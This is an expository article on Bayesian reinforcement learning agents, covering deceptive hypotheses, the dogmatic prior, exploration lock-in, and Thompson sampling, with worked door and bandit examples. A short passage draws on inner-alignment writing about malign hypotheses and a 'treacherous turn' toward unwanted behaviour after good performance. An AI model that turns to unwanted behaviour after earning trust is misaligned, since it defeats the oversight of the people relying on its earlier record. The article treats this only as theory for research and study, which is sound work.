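# Thompson sampling and deceptive hypotheses in general reinforcement learning

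## Agents that learn by acting, and hypotheses that mislead them

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can without knowing beforehand how the environment works. General reinforcement learning drops most of the usual simplifying assumptions about the environment. Much of its theory concerns Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each of many candidate descriptions of the world and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in.

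Thompson sampling is one way for such an agent to choose its actions. The agent picks one description at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if that description were true, and then picks again. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for much simpler problems, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied it in the general setting in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The random draw makes the agent try actions that a Bayesian planner might never try, but it also means that a false description will sometimes determine everything the agent does.

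### Histories, policies and hypotheses

A history is the full list of the agent's actions so far, with the observation and reward (together, the percept) that followed each one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and next action. A hypothesis is a candidate environment, so it is a complete model of the world as the agent experiences it, including what would happen after actions the agent never takes.

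Most reinforcement learning research uses Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision. In the general theory, the whole history can matter. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) suggests that readers used to Markov decision processes think of the history as the state, but the history keeps growing, so no state ever repeats.

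The environment also does not reset. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. They also give the example of a sales representative who cannot restart a relationship with a client. In video games, an agent that loses goes back to the start, so it has little reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to use what it learned. A trap is a situation from which an agent cannot regain the long-term value it has lost, and general environments may contain traps.

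The agent starts with a countable class of hypotheses, which may be infinite, and a prior that gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights summing to one. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is somewhere in this class. Leike considers it a weak assumption if the class is large enough, for instance if it holds every environment that a computer program could simulate. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight:

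$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in the history, taking the actions as given, and $\xi$ is the Bayesian mixture, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. Only percepts change the weights; the agent's choice of action is not evidence about the world. So two hypotheses that gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen keep their initial ratio of weights, however long the history is, and this causes much of the trouble with deceptive hypotheses.

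A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under the mixture. The most famous version is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its class contains all computable environments, and its universal prior gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run this idealised agent exactly, but it remains a standard reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the mixture as the "world model" with which AIXI plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) starts from the same countable class, prior and mixture but builds a different type of agent.

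### Value and the effective horizon

A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so the theory weights the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$ and requires the discounts to have a finite sum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots$$

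The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the futures that can follow $h$ when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total remaining discount, keeps every value between 0 and 1. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step from now on has value 0.5, and the worst possible future has value 0.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps $k$ that holds all but a chosen small share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount, so that $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, that ratio is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $k$ must be at least $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, so the effective horizon is 459 steps. Whatever happens after that can change the value of a policy by at most 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and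 the same $\varepsilon$, the effective horizon is 4,603 steps.

Under geometric discounting, the agent's horizon stays the same for its whole life, but other discounts make it grow. If step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, an agent at step $t$ must look ahead roughly $99t$ steps to cover 99% of the remaining weight, so its horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds some appeal in such horizons, and remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years.

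### Why acting is harder than predicting

A weather forecaster sees each day's weather whatever the forecast was, and the forecast does not affect the weather. Bayesian learning does very well under these conditions. When a predictor with the universal prior predicts a binary sequence that some program can compute, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall this result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, but find nothing comparable for agents.

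An acting agent sees only the consequences of what it does. Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, considers environments in which only one output is correct, such as a lock with a secret code. A predictor that guesses wrong learns the right answer, while an agent that enters a wrong code learns only that this code was wrong. If it takes $K$ bits to describe the environment, the predictor's errors grow in proportion to $K$ and the agent's can grow in proportion to $2^K$. For a 20-bit code, the predictor would make tens of errors, while the agent could make hundreds of thousands.

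The lock allows another try, but the same paper contains a harsher pair of environments, later nicknamed HeavenHell, in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action 0 brings reward 1 for ever and action 1 brings reward 0 for ever; in the other, the two are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can easily choose the right action, but one that does not know must guess, and no single agent does well in both.

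Agents that act also have a convergence guarantee, but it covers only the policy they follow. Leike proves that, under realizability, the value the mixture assigns to this policy converges to its true value with probability one, whatever the policy is. The agent may still underrate another policy, avoid it for that reason, and never gather the evidence that would correct the estimate. For its choices to become right, its predictions would also have to improve for the actions it does not take, and Hutter concedes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there are relevant environments where learning about the actions taken does not bring this improvement.

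Exploration is the natural remedy, since an agent that sometimes takes an action will sometimes see its effects. But the agent forgoes reward while it explores, and in a world with traps it may lose all later reward as well.

### Three kinds of deceptive hypothesis

A deceptive hypothesis here is a false one that fits the history so far and whose best policy is harmful in the true environment. Many other false hypotheses do no damage, because the policy that is best under them is also good in reality. The word "deceptive" implies no intention. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay on learned models that pursue goals of their own, Abram Demski similarly uses "malign hypothesis" for any hypothesis that produces catastrophic output, and "treacherous turn" for a change to unwanted behaviour after a period of good performance, whether or not it involves deliberate deceit.

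However, hypotheses affect actions differently in imitation learning and general reinforcement learning. In the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues, a hypothesis is a model of a human demonstrator, so its predictions are themselves actions. In general reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is a model of the world, and it affects the agent's actions only through the policy that would be best if it were true. A hypothesis can therefore be accurate about nearly everything and still do great harm if its one error concerns something the best policy depends on. Demski points out more generally that rare predictive errors can be catastrophic for planning when they occur in the worst places instead of at random.

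The literature has no settled names for the ways this happens, but it helps to sort deceptive hypotheses by when the agent would see evidence against them.

A forbidding hypothesis falsely predicts ruin if the agent tries some action. The optimal policy under this hypothesis avoids that action, so an agent that follows this policy never makes the observation that would refute the hypothesis, and it misses whatever it could have gained. An extreme example is the environment behind Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from a prescribed policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites this prior as a notable reason AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

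A luring hypothesis falsely predicts high reward for some action. An agent following its best policy takes that action, and the disappointing result immediately counts as evidence against the hypothesis. In a game that restarts, the mistake wastes one round. If the action leads into a trap, the agent discovers the mistake too late to make use of what it has learned.

A delayed hypothesis agrees with the true environment under every policy until a certain step, and then departs from it. Exploration before that step can't distinguish the two, because both assign the same probabilities to every percept whatever the agent does, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. A sensible prior can't simply exclude such hypotheses, because things do change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) observes that a Bayesian prior should always leave some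 probability for a fact eventually ceasing to be true. A prior that favours short programs may also give a delayed hypothesis substantial weight, since its program only needs to add a date and a description of the change to the true environment's program.

These patterns can occur together. Michael Cohen announced the imitation paper in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and a commenter there constructed a hard case for any learner of this type. The learner faces a series of decisions. On one of them, which it cannot identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer. On each of the others, one bad hypothesis wrongly classifies the right action as catastrophic, and the rest give the correct answer.

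### The door

A small example shows most of the difficulty. An agent stands in a room with a closed door. At every step it can stay, which gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing, or open the door, which is irreversible. The agent has two hypotheses about what happens if it opens the door. Under hypothesis G (good), the reward is 1 at that step and every later one, and under hypothesis B (bad), it is 0 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are as follows.

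| Policy | Value if G is true | Value if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open at once | 1 | 0 |
| Stay for 459 steps, then open | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The best policy under G is to open the door immediately, and the best policy under B is never to open it. If G is true, B is a forbidding hypothesis, and an agent that acts on it gives up half of the attainable value for ever. If B is true, G is a luring hypothesis, and the open door is a trap. The last row shows the effect of the effective horizon. Opening the door 459 steps from now hardly affects the current value in either world, although the agent's prospects when it does open the door are the same as for an immediate opening.

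Like HeavenHell, the example depends on a single irreversible act. Here, though, the agent has the safe alternative of staying in the room, so it can put off the test indefinitely. One opening would show whether G or B is true, but the agent learns nothing until then, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for staying, with certainty. If the agent begins with a weight of 0.3 on G and 0.7 on B, it has exactly those weights after a thousand steps in the room.

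A delayed hypothesis would survive even that. Suppose B is true and a third hypothesis, D, matches B up to step 999 but predicts that a door still closed at step 1,000 can be opened for a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that opens the door at step 10 refutes G but does not change the ratio between D and B. An agent that acts on D keeps the door closed and earns 0.5 per step, as a cautious agent would, then opens the door at step 1,000 and enters the trap.

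When an agent considers only G and B, and G is true, it needs something that will make it open the door despite B. Thompson sampling does this because the agent eventually draws G and acts on it. But in the world where B is true, the closed door looks the same and the weights are the same, so the agent draws G just as often. Does Thompson sampling therefore let G mislead the agent in that world?

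## Why a Bayes-optimal agent may never test a forbidden action

Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent is in the same room. It plans with the whole mixture, without drawing a hypothesis at random, and gives a weight of 0.95 to B, the hypothesis of ruin, and 0.05 to G. Opening the door then has an expected value of $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.05$, and staying has a value of 0.5, so the agent stays.

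Postponing the test is still worse than never testing. A plan to open the door after $k$ steps is worth $0.5\,(1-0.99^k) + 0.05 \times 0.99^k$, which for every $k$ is less than the 0.5 the agent expects from always staying. Since staying teaches the agent nothing, it faces the same choice with the same weights at the next step and stays again. If G is true, the result is lock-in, meaning the agent never takes the action that would correct its false belief. Any weight above 0.5 on B has the same effect.

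The agent's calculation is correct and accounts for the value of learning, since the expected value of a plan includes whatever the agent could do with the information it gains. Here the agent gets the information only after the irreversible act, when it can no longer use it.

Leike and Hutter's theorem on the dogmatic prior shows that a larger hypothesis class does not protect the agent. AIXI considers all computable environments, which should include some where opening the door is the better choice, but it may still never open it.

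### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$ (one that gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class), Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\tau$, for "threat". As long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\tau$ produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\tau$ gives a reward of 0 forever. A computer can simulate $\tau$ as well as it can simulate $\xi$, because it only needs to run $\pi$ too and compare its actions with the agent's. So $\tau$ belongs to the class, and a prior can give it any weight below 1.

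Now choose a small number $\varepsilon > 0$ and mix the two:

$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\tau + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

(Leike and Hutter use weights of $1/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, which have the same ratio.) The result is still a universal mixture. Every environment with positive weight in $\xi$, including the true one, still has positive weight, so realizability holds. The true environment is only less probable by a constant factor.

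Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ through some history $h$. Since $\tau$ copies $\xi$ on this path, $\tau(h) = \xi(h)$, and therefore $\xi'(h)$ has the same value too. Bayes' rule gives

$$w(\tau \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\tau(h)}{\xi'(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The posterior weight of the threat $\tau$ stays equal to its prior weight, however long the agent follows $\pi$. The agent still learns during this time, because the hypotheses inside $\xi$ that predict badly lose weight and its forecasts of what will happen under $\pi$ become accurate. But $\tau$ copies the whole mixture, so its predictions improve exactly as much as those of $\xi$.

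The comparison between actions now takes two lines. Let $\alpha$ be the action that $\pi$ takes after $h$, and $\beta$ any other action. Write $V^*$ for the best value attainable by any policy after the given action. Then

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha) \;\ge\; V^\pi_{\xi'}(h\alpha) = V^\pi_{\xi}(h)$$

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

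The first line holds because both parts of the mixture assign $\pi$ the same value. In the second line, $\tau$ contributes nothing after a deviation, and $\xi$ contributes at most 1, the maximum value. So whenever the expected value of $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\pi$ is the policy of staying in the room for ever, which earns 0.5. The threat $\tau$ then has a weight of about 0.91, so no deviation from $\pi$ can be worth more than about 0.09. Even if the ordinary mixture were certain that opening the door brings full reward for ever, the agent would value opening it at about 0.09 and would stay. In effect, $\tau$ is a forbidding hypothesis that applies to every deviation from $\pi$.

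A smaller weight on the threat can be enough. If the threat has weight $w$, a deviation from $\pi$ is worth at most $1-w$, so the agent follows $\pi$ whenever $\pi$ is worth more than $1-w$. If $\pi$ earns 0.5, for example, any weight above 0.5 suffices.

Leike later proved a version of the theorem that also covers classes that do not contain their own mixture. In this version, each hypothesis has a twin that agrees with it as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes any departure, so the agent cannot tell the two apart while it follows $\pi$. The twins together have weight $1-\varepsilon$.

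### What the agent will imitate, and when it breaks out

Since $\pi$ was arbitrary, the construction can make a Bayes-optimal agent imitate almost any policy. As a corollary, for every computable policy and every $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior whose Bayes-optimal agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's initial value in every environment, even incomputable ones. For the proof, let $k$ be an effective horizon, a number of steps after which less than $\varepsilon$ of the discount remains. Actions and percepts are finite in number, so there are only finitely many histories of that length, and $\pi$ has positive expected value under the mixture after each of them. If the threat has enough prior weight to deter deviation even where this value is lowest, the agent copies $\pi$ for all $k$ steps, and its later actions hardly affect its initial value.

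The result is stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some step have no weight. For every deterministic policy, computable or not, there is then a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy up to that step.

The theorem applies only while the expected value of $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so even a mediocre policy can hold the agent. Below that threshold, the agent has little to lose and may deviate. If deviating brings any reward above zero, this refutes $\tau$, and the agent goes back to planning with the ordinary mixture. *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the theorem, gives the example of an agent whose prior makes it expect hell unless it keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could in principle withhold all reward until it tried something else, but if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional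 stray reward might keep it printing.

In prediction tasks, whether an agent abandons the dogma can depend on its horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. That policy earns 1/3 on average, so a long-sighted agent with a small $\varepsilon$ sticks to it, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent with a constant horizon of one step does succeed at sequence prediction, being "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Over one step, the value of the dogma is just the next expected reward. Once the agent has learned the pattern, this value is close to zero whenever the policy is about to make an error, so the agent tries the other bit and finds that nothing terrible happens. Over a long horizon, the average also includes future successes,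 so the expected value never drops low enough for the agent to try.

### Every prior fails somewhere

The dogmatic prior theorem concerns badly chosen priors. It leaves open whether a well-chosen prior would let a Bayes-optimal agent learn to act well in every environment. The relevant standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to converge to the best value attainable from its current situation. A weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

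According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. The result covers every static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes at the start and then changes only by Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter call this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against collecting reward in a principled way.

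Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment $\mu$ where one action always pays 0.5 and the other leads into a corridor of zero rewards. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is long enough that only a share $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left when it comes out. Exploring later therefore takes more steps, and the agent still loses nearly all the discounted reward it could have earned from that point on.

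Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entry, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. The mixture's estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value, so at late entries this estimate would approach zero. However, because $\mu$ is deterministic and true, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$, and in $\mu$ the safe action earns 0.5 forever. The mixture must therefore give the best available plan, which the Bayes-optimal agent follows, a value of at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent enters the corridor only finitely often and never explores again after some step $t_0$.

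Now consider an environment that matches $\mu$ up to $t_0$ and then changes so that the neglected action pays 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts as before and keeps taking the safe action, so at every later step it earns 0.5 where it could earn 1. Averaging over time does not remove this gap, so the agent fails the weak standard too. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent has settled on a strategy and expects no gain from further tests.

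The failure has a different source in each result. Leike and Hutter start with a given policy and construct a prior that makes the agent follow it. Orseau's theorem shows that for any prior over the class of all computable environments, there is an environment in which the agent stops exploring too early.

The Bayes-optimal agent does become asymptotically optimal in a smaller class of environments if the class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and the effective horizon grows without limit. In an ergodic process, the agent can get from every state to every other, so there are no traps. Leike explains that the agent can explore the whole environment to a given accuracy in a fixed number of steps, which take up a smaller and smaller part of the growing horizon. This argument fails if the horizon is bounded, and a dogmatic prior can then keep the agent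 from exploring even though the environment has no traps.

### An agent that explores and then stops

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of this with an unremarkable prior. An agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Under hypothesis $\nu_i$, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. Under $\nu_\infty$, it always gives 0. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to $\nu_\infty$ and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $\nu_i$, so $\nu_0$ has 1/4 and $\nu_1$ has 1/12. The discount factor is 0.9.

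At step 0 the agent has good reason to try action 1. With probability 1/4 the reward is 1 immediately, and the agent can then repeat the action for ever. Otherwise it loses one step and returns to action 0. This plan is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

against 0.5 for never testing. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores early in its life.

Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This refutes $\nu_0$ to $\nu_{100}$ and raises the weight of $\nu_\infty$ to 102/103. Another test would cost a step's reward if $\nu_\infty$ is true, and could bring at most a value of 1 if it is false. Its value is therefore at most

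$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. The agent takes action 0, which tells it nothing about action 1, so the weights stay where they are and the same comparison keeps it from testing at every later step. If $\nu_{150}$ is the true hypothesis, the better action becomes available at step 150 and the agent never finds out.

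Cohen and colleagues use step 100 for illustration, but the same bound already rules out further tests after a failure at step 9. Such an agent can make at most ten failed tests: nine at steps 0 to 8, and one later. A more patient agent explores for longer, but the bound eventually stops its tests too. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rules out further tests only after a failure at step 99 or later.

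The false hypothesis that prevails here, $\nu_\infty$, predicts that a test will waste one step, not that it will lead to hell. This prediction was correct for every test the agent made. $\nu_\infty$ is a much milder forbidding hypothesis than $\tau$, but it is enough to deter a Bayes-optimal agent from testing.

### Are the priors to blame?

One objection to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would use it. The threat has a high weight because somebody designed the prior that way, and several participants in the LessWrong discussion expected that an ordinary programming language, chosen without that aim, would not produce such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their priors are unnatural, but it is difficult to say what a natural prior would be.

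The universal prior depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because it changes the number of a predictor's errors by at most a constant, but AIXI has no such guarantee. One could try to limit bias by requiring that a machine and the reference machine can each simulate the other with a short additional program, but this would not exclude a dogmatic machine that enforces a simple policy such as "do nothing". The dogmatic machine needs only $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits to run the ordinary one, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In the other direction, the length of the additional program depends mainly on the complexity of the enforced policy. The requirement also presupposes a choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried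 to avoid that choice by looking for a stable distribution over all machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists.

The objection still has some force. The dogmatic machine has a short program, but that does not make anyone likely to pick it by accident. The theorem proves that universality alone does not exclude threats of this kind, but it does not estimate how much weight an innocently chosen prior would give them.

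Lock-in can also occur without universal priors, even in bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates and nothing is irreversible. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes Brezzi and Lai, who generalised Rothschild's 1974 result that a player who acts optimally with discounted rewards may stop learning before finding out which machine is best. The survey adds that this holds only with discounting. In 1981 Kelly proved that the corresponding rule for undiscounted rewards leads to complete learning. Leike and Hutter give a similar explanation for AIXI, which is that a discounting agent doesn't have time to explore enough and must start collecting rewards while it still relies heavily on its prior.

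Another suggestion from the discussion was to correct a bad prior during an initial learning phase, in which the operators would override the agent's choices and make it produce the forbidden outputs, so that it sees that no hell follows. This would work against $\tau$, but only for actions the operators are willing to order. One participant asked about a prior with a large weight on a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up. No acceptable training phase would remove that hypothesis.

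### Is the refusal a mistake?

A more serious defence of the Bayes-optimal agent accepts all of this but denies that it is a fault. If the agent has a credence of 0.95 that the door leads to permanent ruin, opening it would be reckless. Participants in the LessWrong discussion compared the case to a physics experiment that would distinguish between two theories but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment must depend on how probable that theory is, and a rule that required a minimum amount of experimentation regardless of the prior would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take a similar view. They write that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior", given their own result that an agent that must learn every environment will be destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous ones. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly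 if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, despite how much he might have gained.

This is right as a defence of the decision. The closed door looks the same whether B or G is true, so nobody could ask the agent to open it in only one of those worlds.

But the defence that an agent acts optimally given its beliefs excludes almost no behaviour, because by the corollary on imitation, nearly every computable policy is close to optimal under some universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior as weights, though others may do better in individual environments. That average is also the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of general intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent and the measure use different priors, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily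 close to the lowest possible value. They also show that there is a prior under which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest.

Pareto optimality is a weaker criterion that does not refer to the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI meets this criterion, but in the class of all computable environments every policy does, so the criterion cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. For each policy, there is an environment that gives it high reward and gives low reward to any policy that behaves differently.

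So whether the refusal is sensible depends on where the 0.95 came from. A person who won't jump off a roof has seen other things fall, which is evidence about a jump they have never made. The weight on $\tau$ has no such support, because the agent had it before the first observation and nothing it sees while it obeys can change it. The expected-value calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only the current weights.

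Leike and Hutter's remedy is to add exploration that does not depend on this calculation, which Thompson sampling does through its random draw. To escape lock-in whatever its prior, an agent must sometimes take an action that has a lower expected value under its own mixture, and in some of those cases B will be true.

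## How Thompson sampling tests a forbidden action

Thompson sampling opens the door because it acts on one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging G and B. The agent draws G with probability 0.05 or B with probability 0.95, and for a while does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. Nothing it sees in the room lowers the chance that the next draw gives G, so it eventually draws G and opens the door.

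### From slot machines to general environments

Thompson's 1933 rule chooses among options with unknown success rates. It picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. An agent can do this by drawing a success rate for each option from its current beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. The agent still sometimes picks an option that has poor results but few trials.

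Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes, where an action also affects what the agent can do later. At the start of each trial, Strens's agent samples a model of the whole process from its posterior, computes the best policy for that model and follows it until the trial ends. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, later proved a bound on this method's expected regret, the reward an agent forgoes compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. In tasks made up of fixed-length episodes, expected regret over $T$ steps grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

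The extension to general environments started from a different problem. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008; journal version 2010), Ortega and Braun imagine a designer who has a specialist agent for every possible environment but does not know which environment is real. They look for the single agent that stays closest, on average, to the right specialist. In their first solution, the agent mistakenly treats its own actions as evidence about the environment.

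In the door example, the specialist for G opens the door at once and the specialist for B stays. Suppose the agent draws B's specialist and stays for one step. If it counts its own action as evidence, the weight of G drops to zero, because G's specialist would never have stayed. The agent can then never draw G's specialist again, even though it has learned nothing about the door. Ortega and Braun correct this by updating only on what the environment returns, which gives Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step.

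They proved that this rule converges to the right specialist, but only for finitely many hypotheses and under conditions that Leike and colleagues call "arguably quite strong". Leike and colleagues dropped those conditions and allowed any countable class of hypotheses. They also returned to Strens's suggestion of relating the time between draws to how far ahead the agent is likely to need to plan.

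### The algorithm

The version of Leike and colleagues is a loop:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot \mid h)$.
2. Follow the policy that is optimal under $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $t$ is the current step and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the effective horizon that leaves out a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount.
3. Return to line 1.

The steps between two draws form a block. The agent uses all the percepts it receives during a block to update the weights for the next draw. It finishes the current block even if those percepts contradict $\rho$, so a bad draw can continue to cause harm until the block ends.

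The designer chooses the numbers $\varepsilon_t$ in advance so that they decrease towards zero. The blocks therefore get longer over time, though slowly under geometric discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a block lasts 459 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, 688 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$ and 917 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.0001$.

### How long the door stays closed

Leike and colleagues give no waiting times, but those for the door are easy to calculate. Suppose G is true and has a weight of 0.05. If the agent draws B, it stays in the room for the whole block, learns nothing and starts the next block with the same weights. The probability that the door is still closed after $n$ blocks is therefore $0.95^n$, which is 0.488 for $n = 14$ and 0.099 for $n = 45$. So the agent has at least a 0.5 probability of opening the door within 14 blocks, and at least a 0.9 probability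 within 45. Once it does, the first reward of 1 rules out B, and the agent draws G from then on.

If each block lasts 459 steps, the fourteenth begins after 5,967 steps and the forty-fifth after 20,196. A discounting agent at step 0 gives very little weight to rewards that far away. In the world where G is true, the initial value of Thompson sampling is about 0.525, compared with 0.5 for never opening the door and 1 for opening it immediately. The advantage of Thompson sampling appears later, when its value rises to 1 in the block that draws G, while the Bayes-optimal agent's value stays at 0.5 forever.

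The same calculation works for any test. Let $q$ be the total weight of the hypotheses whose optimal policy would carry out the test in the coming block. If $q$ stays constant, the agent needs $1/q$ draws on average to draw one of these hypotheses.

| Weight $q$ | Average number of draws | Blocks for an even chance | Blocks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 230 |
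| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1,386 | 4,605 |
| $2^{-100}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{30}$ |

In the last row, Thompson sampling solves the problem only in theory. An agent that took a billion steps per second, in blocks of 459 steps, would need on average more than a million times the age of the universe to test the forbidden action. Yet a weight as small as the one in that row arises easily under a universal prior, where each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. A hundred bits correspond to about a dozen characters of program text.

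A hypothesis with a small prior weight can end up with a large posterior weight. If a complicated hypothesis correctly predicts a hundred observations that its rivals treat as coin flips, its weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of $2^{100}$. But the true hypothesis gains no weight relative to a forbidding hypothesis that agrees with it about everything the agent has seen. If the truth starts out $2^{100}$ times less probable than such a rival, it stays that way until someone tests the forbidden action.

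With the dogmatic prior, Thompson sampling makes the wait before the agent tests the forbidden action finite instead of infinite. The threat $\tau$ keeps its weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ while the agent obeys, so the agent draws every other hypothesis less often than it would without the threat, by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. This factor is 11 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,001 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Leike and colleagues offer Thompson sampling as a remedy for the effects of bad priors, but it is a partial one because the prior still determines how long the agent takes to learn, though no longer whether it ever does.

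With Thompson sampling, the agent in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's milder example also never stops testing the doubtful action for good, though its tests become rare. The agent tries the action at step 100, receives no reward and puts a weight of 102/103 on the hypothesis that the action never gives any. The remaining 1/103 belongs to hypotheses under which the action starts to give reward at some later step. As the steps go by, the action is worth testing again under more of these hypotheses, so the chance of a test in each block rises towards 1/103. After a failed test at step $s$, the limit is $1/(s+3)$, so an agent that fails again at step 5,000 has at most about one chance in 5,000 of testing the action in each later block.

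### The mixture as one of the hypotheses

Some large environment classes, including the kind used to define AIXI, contain their own Bayesian mixture. Leike and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling can then behave almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent it is supposed to improve on.

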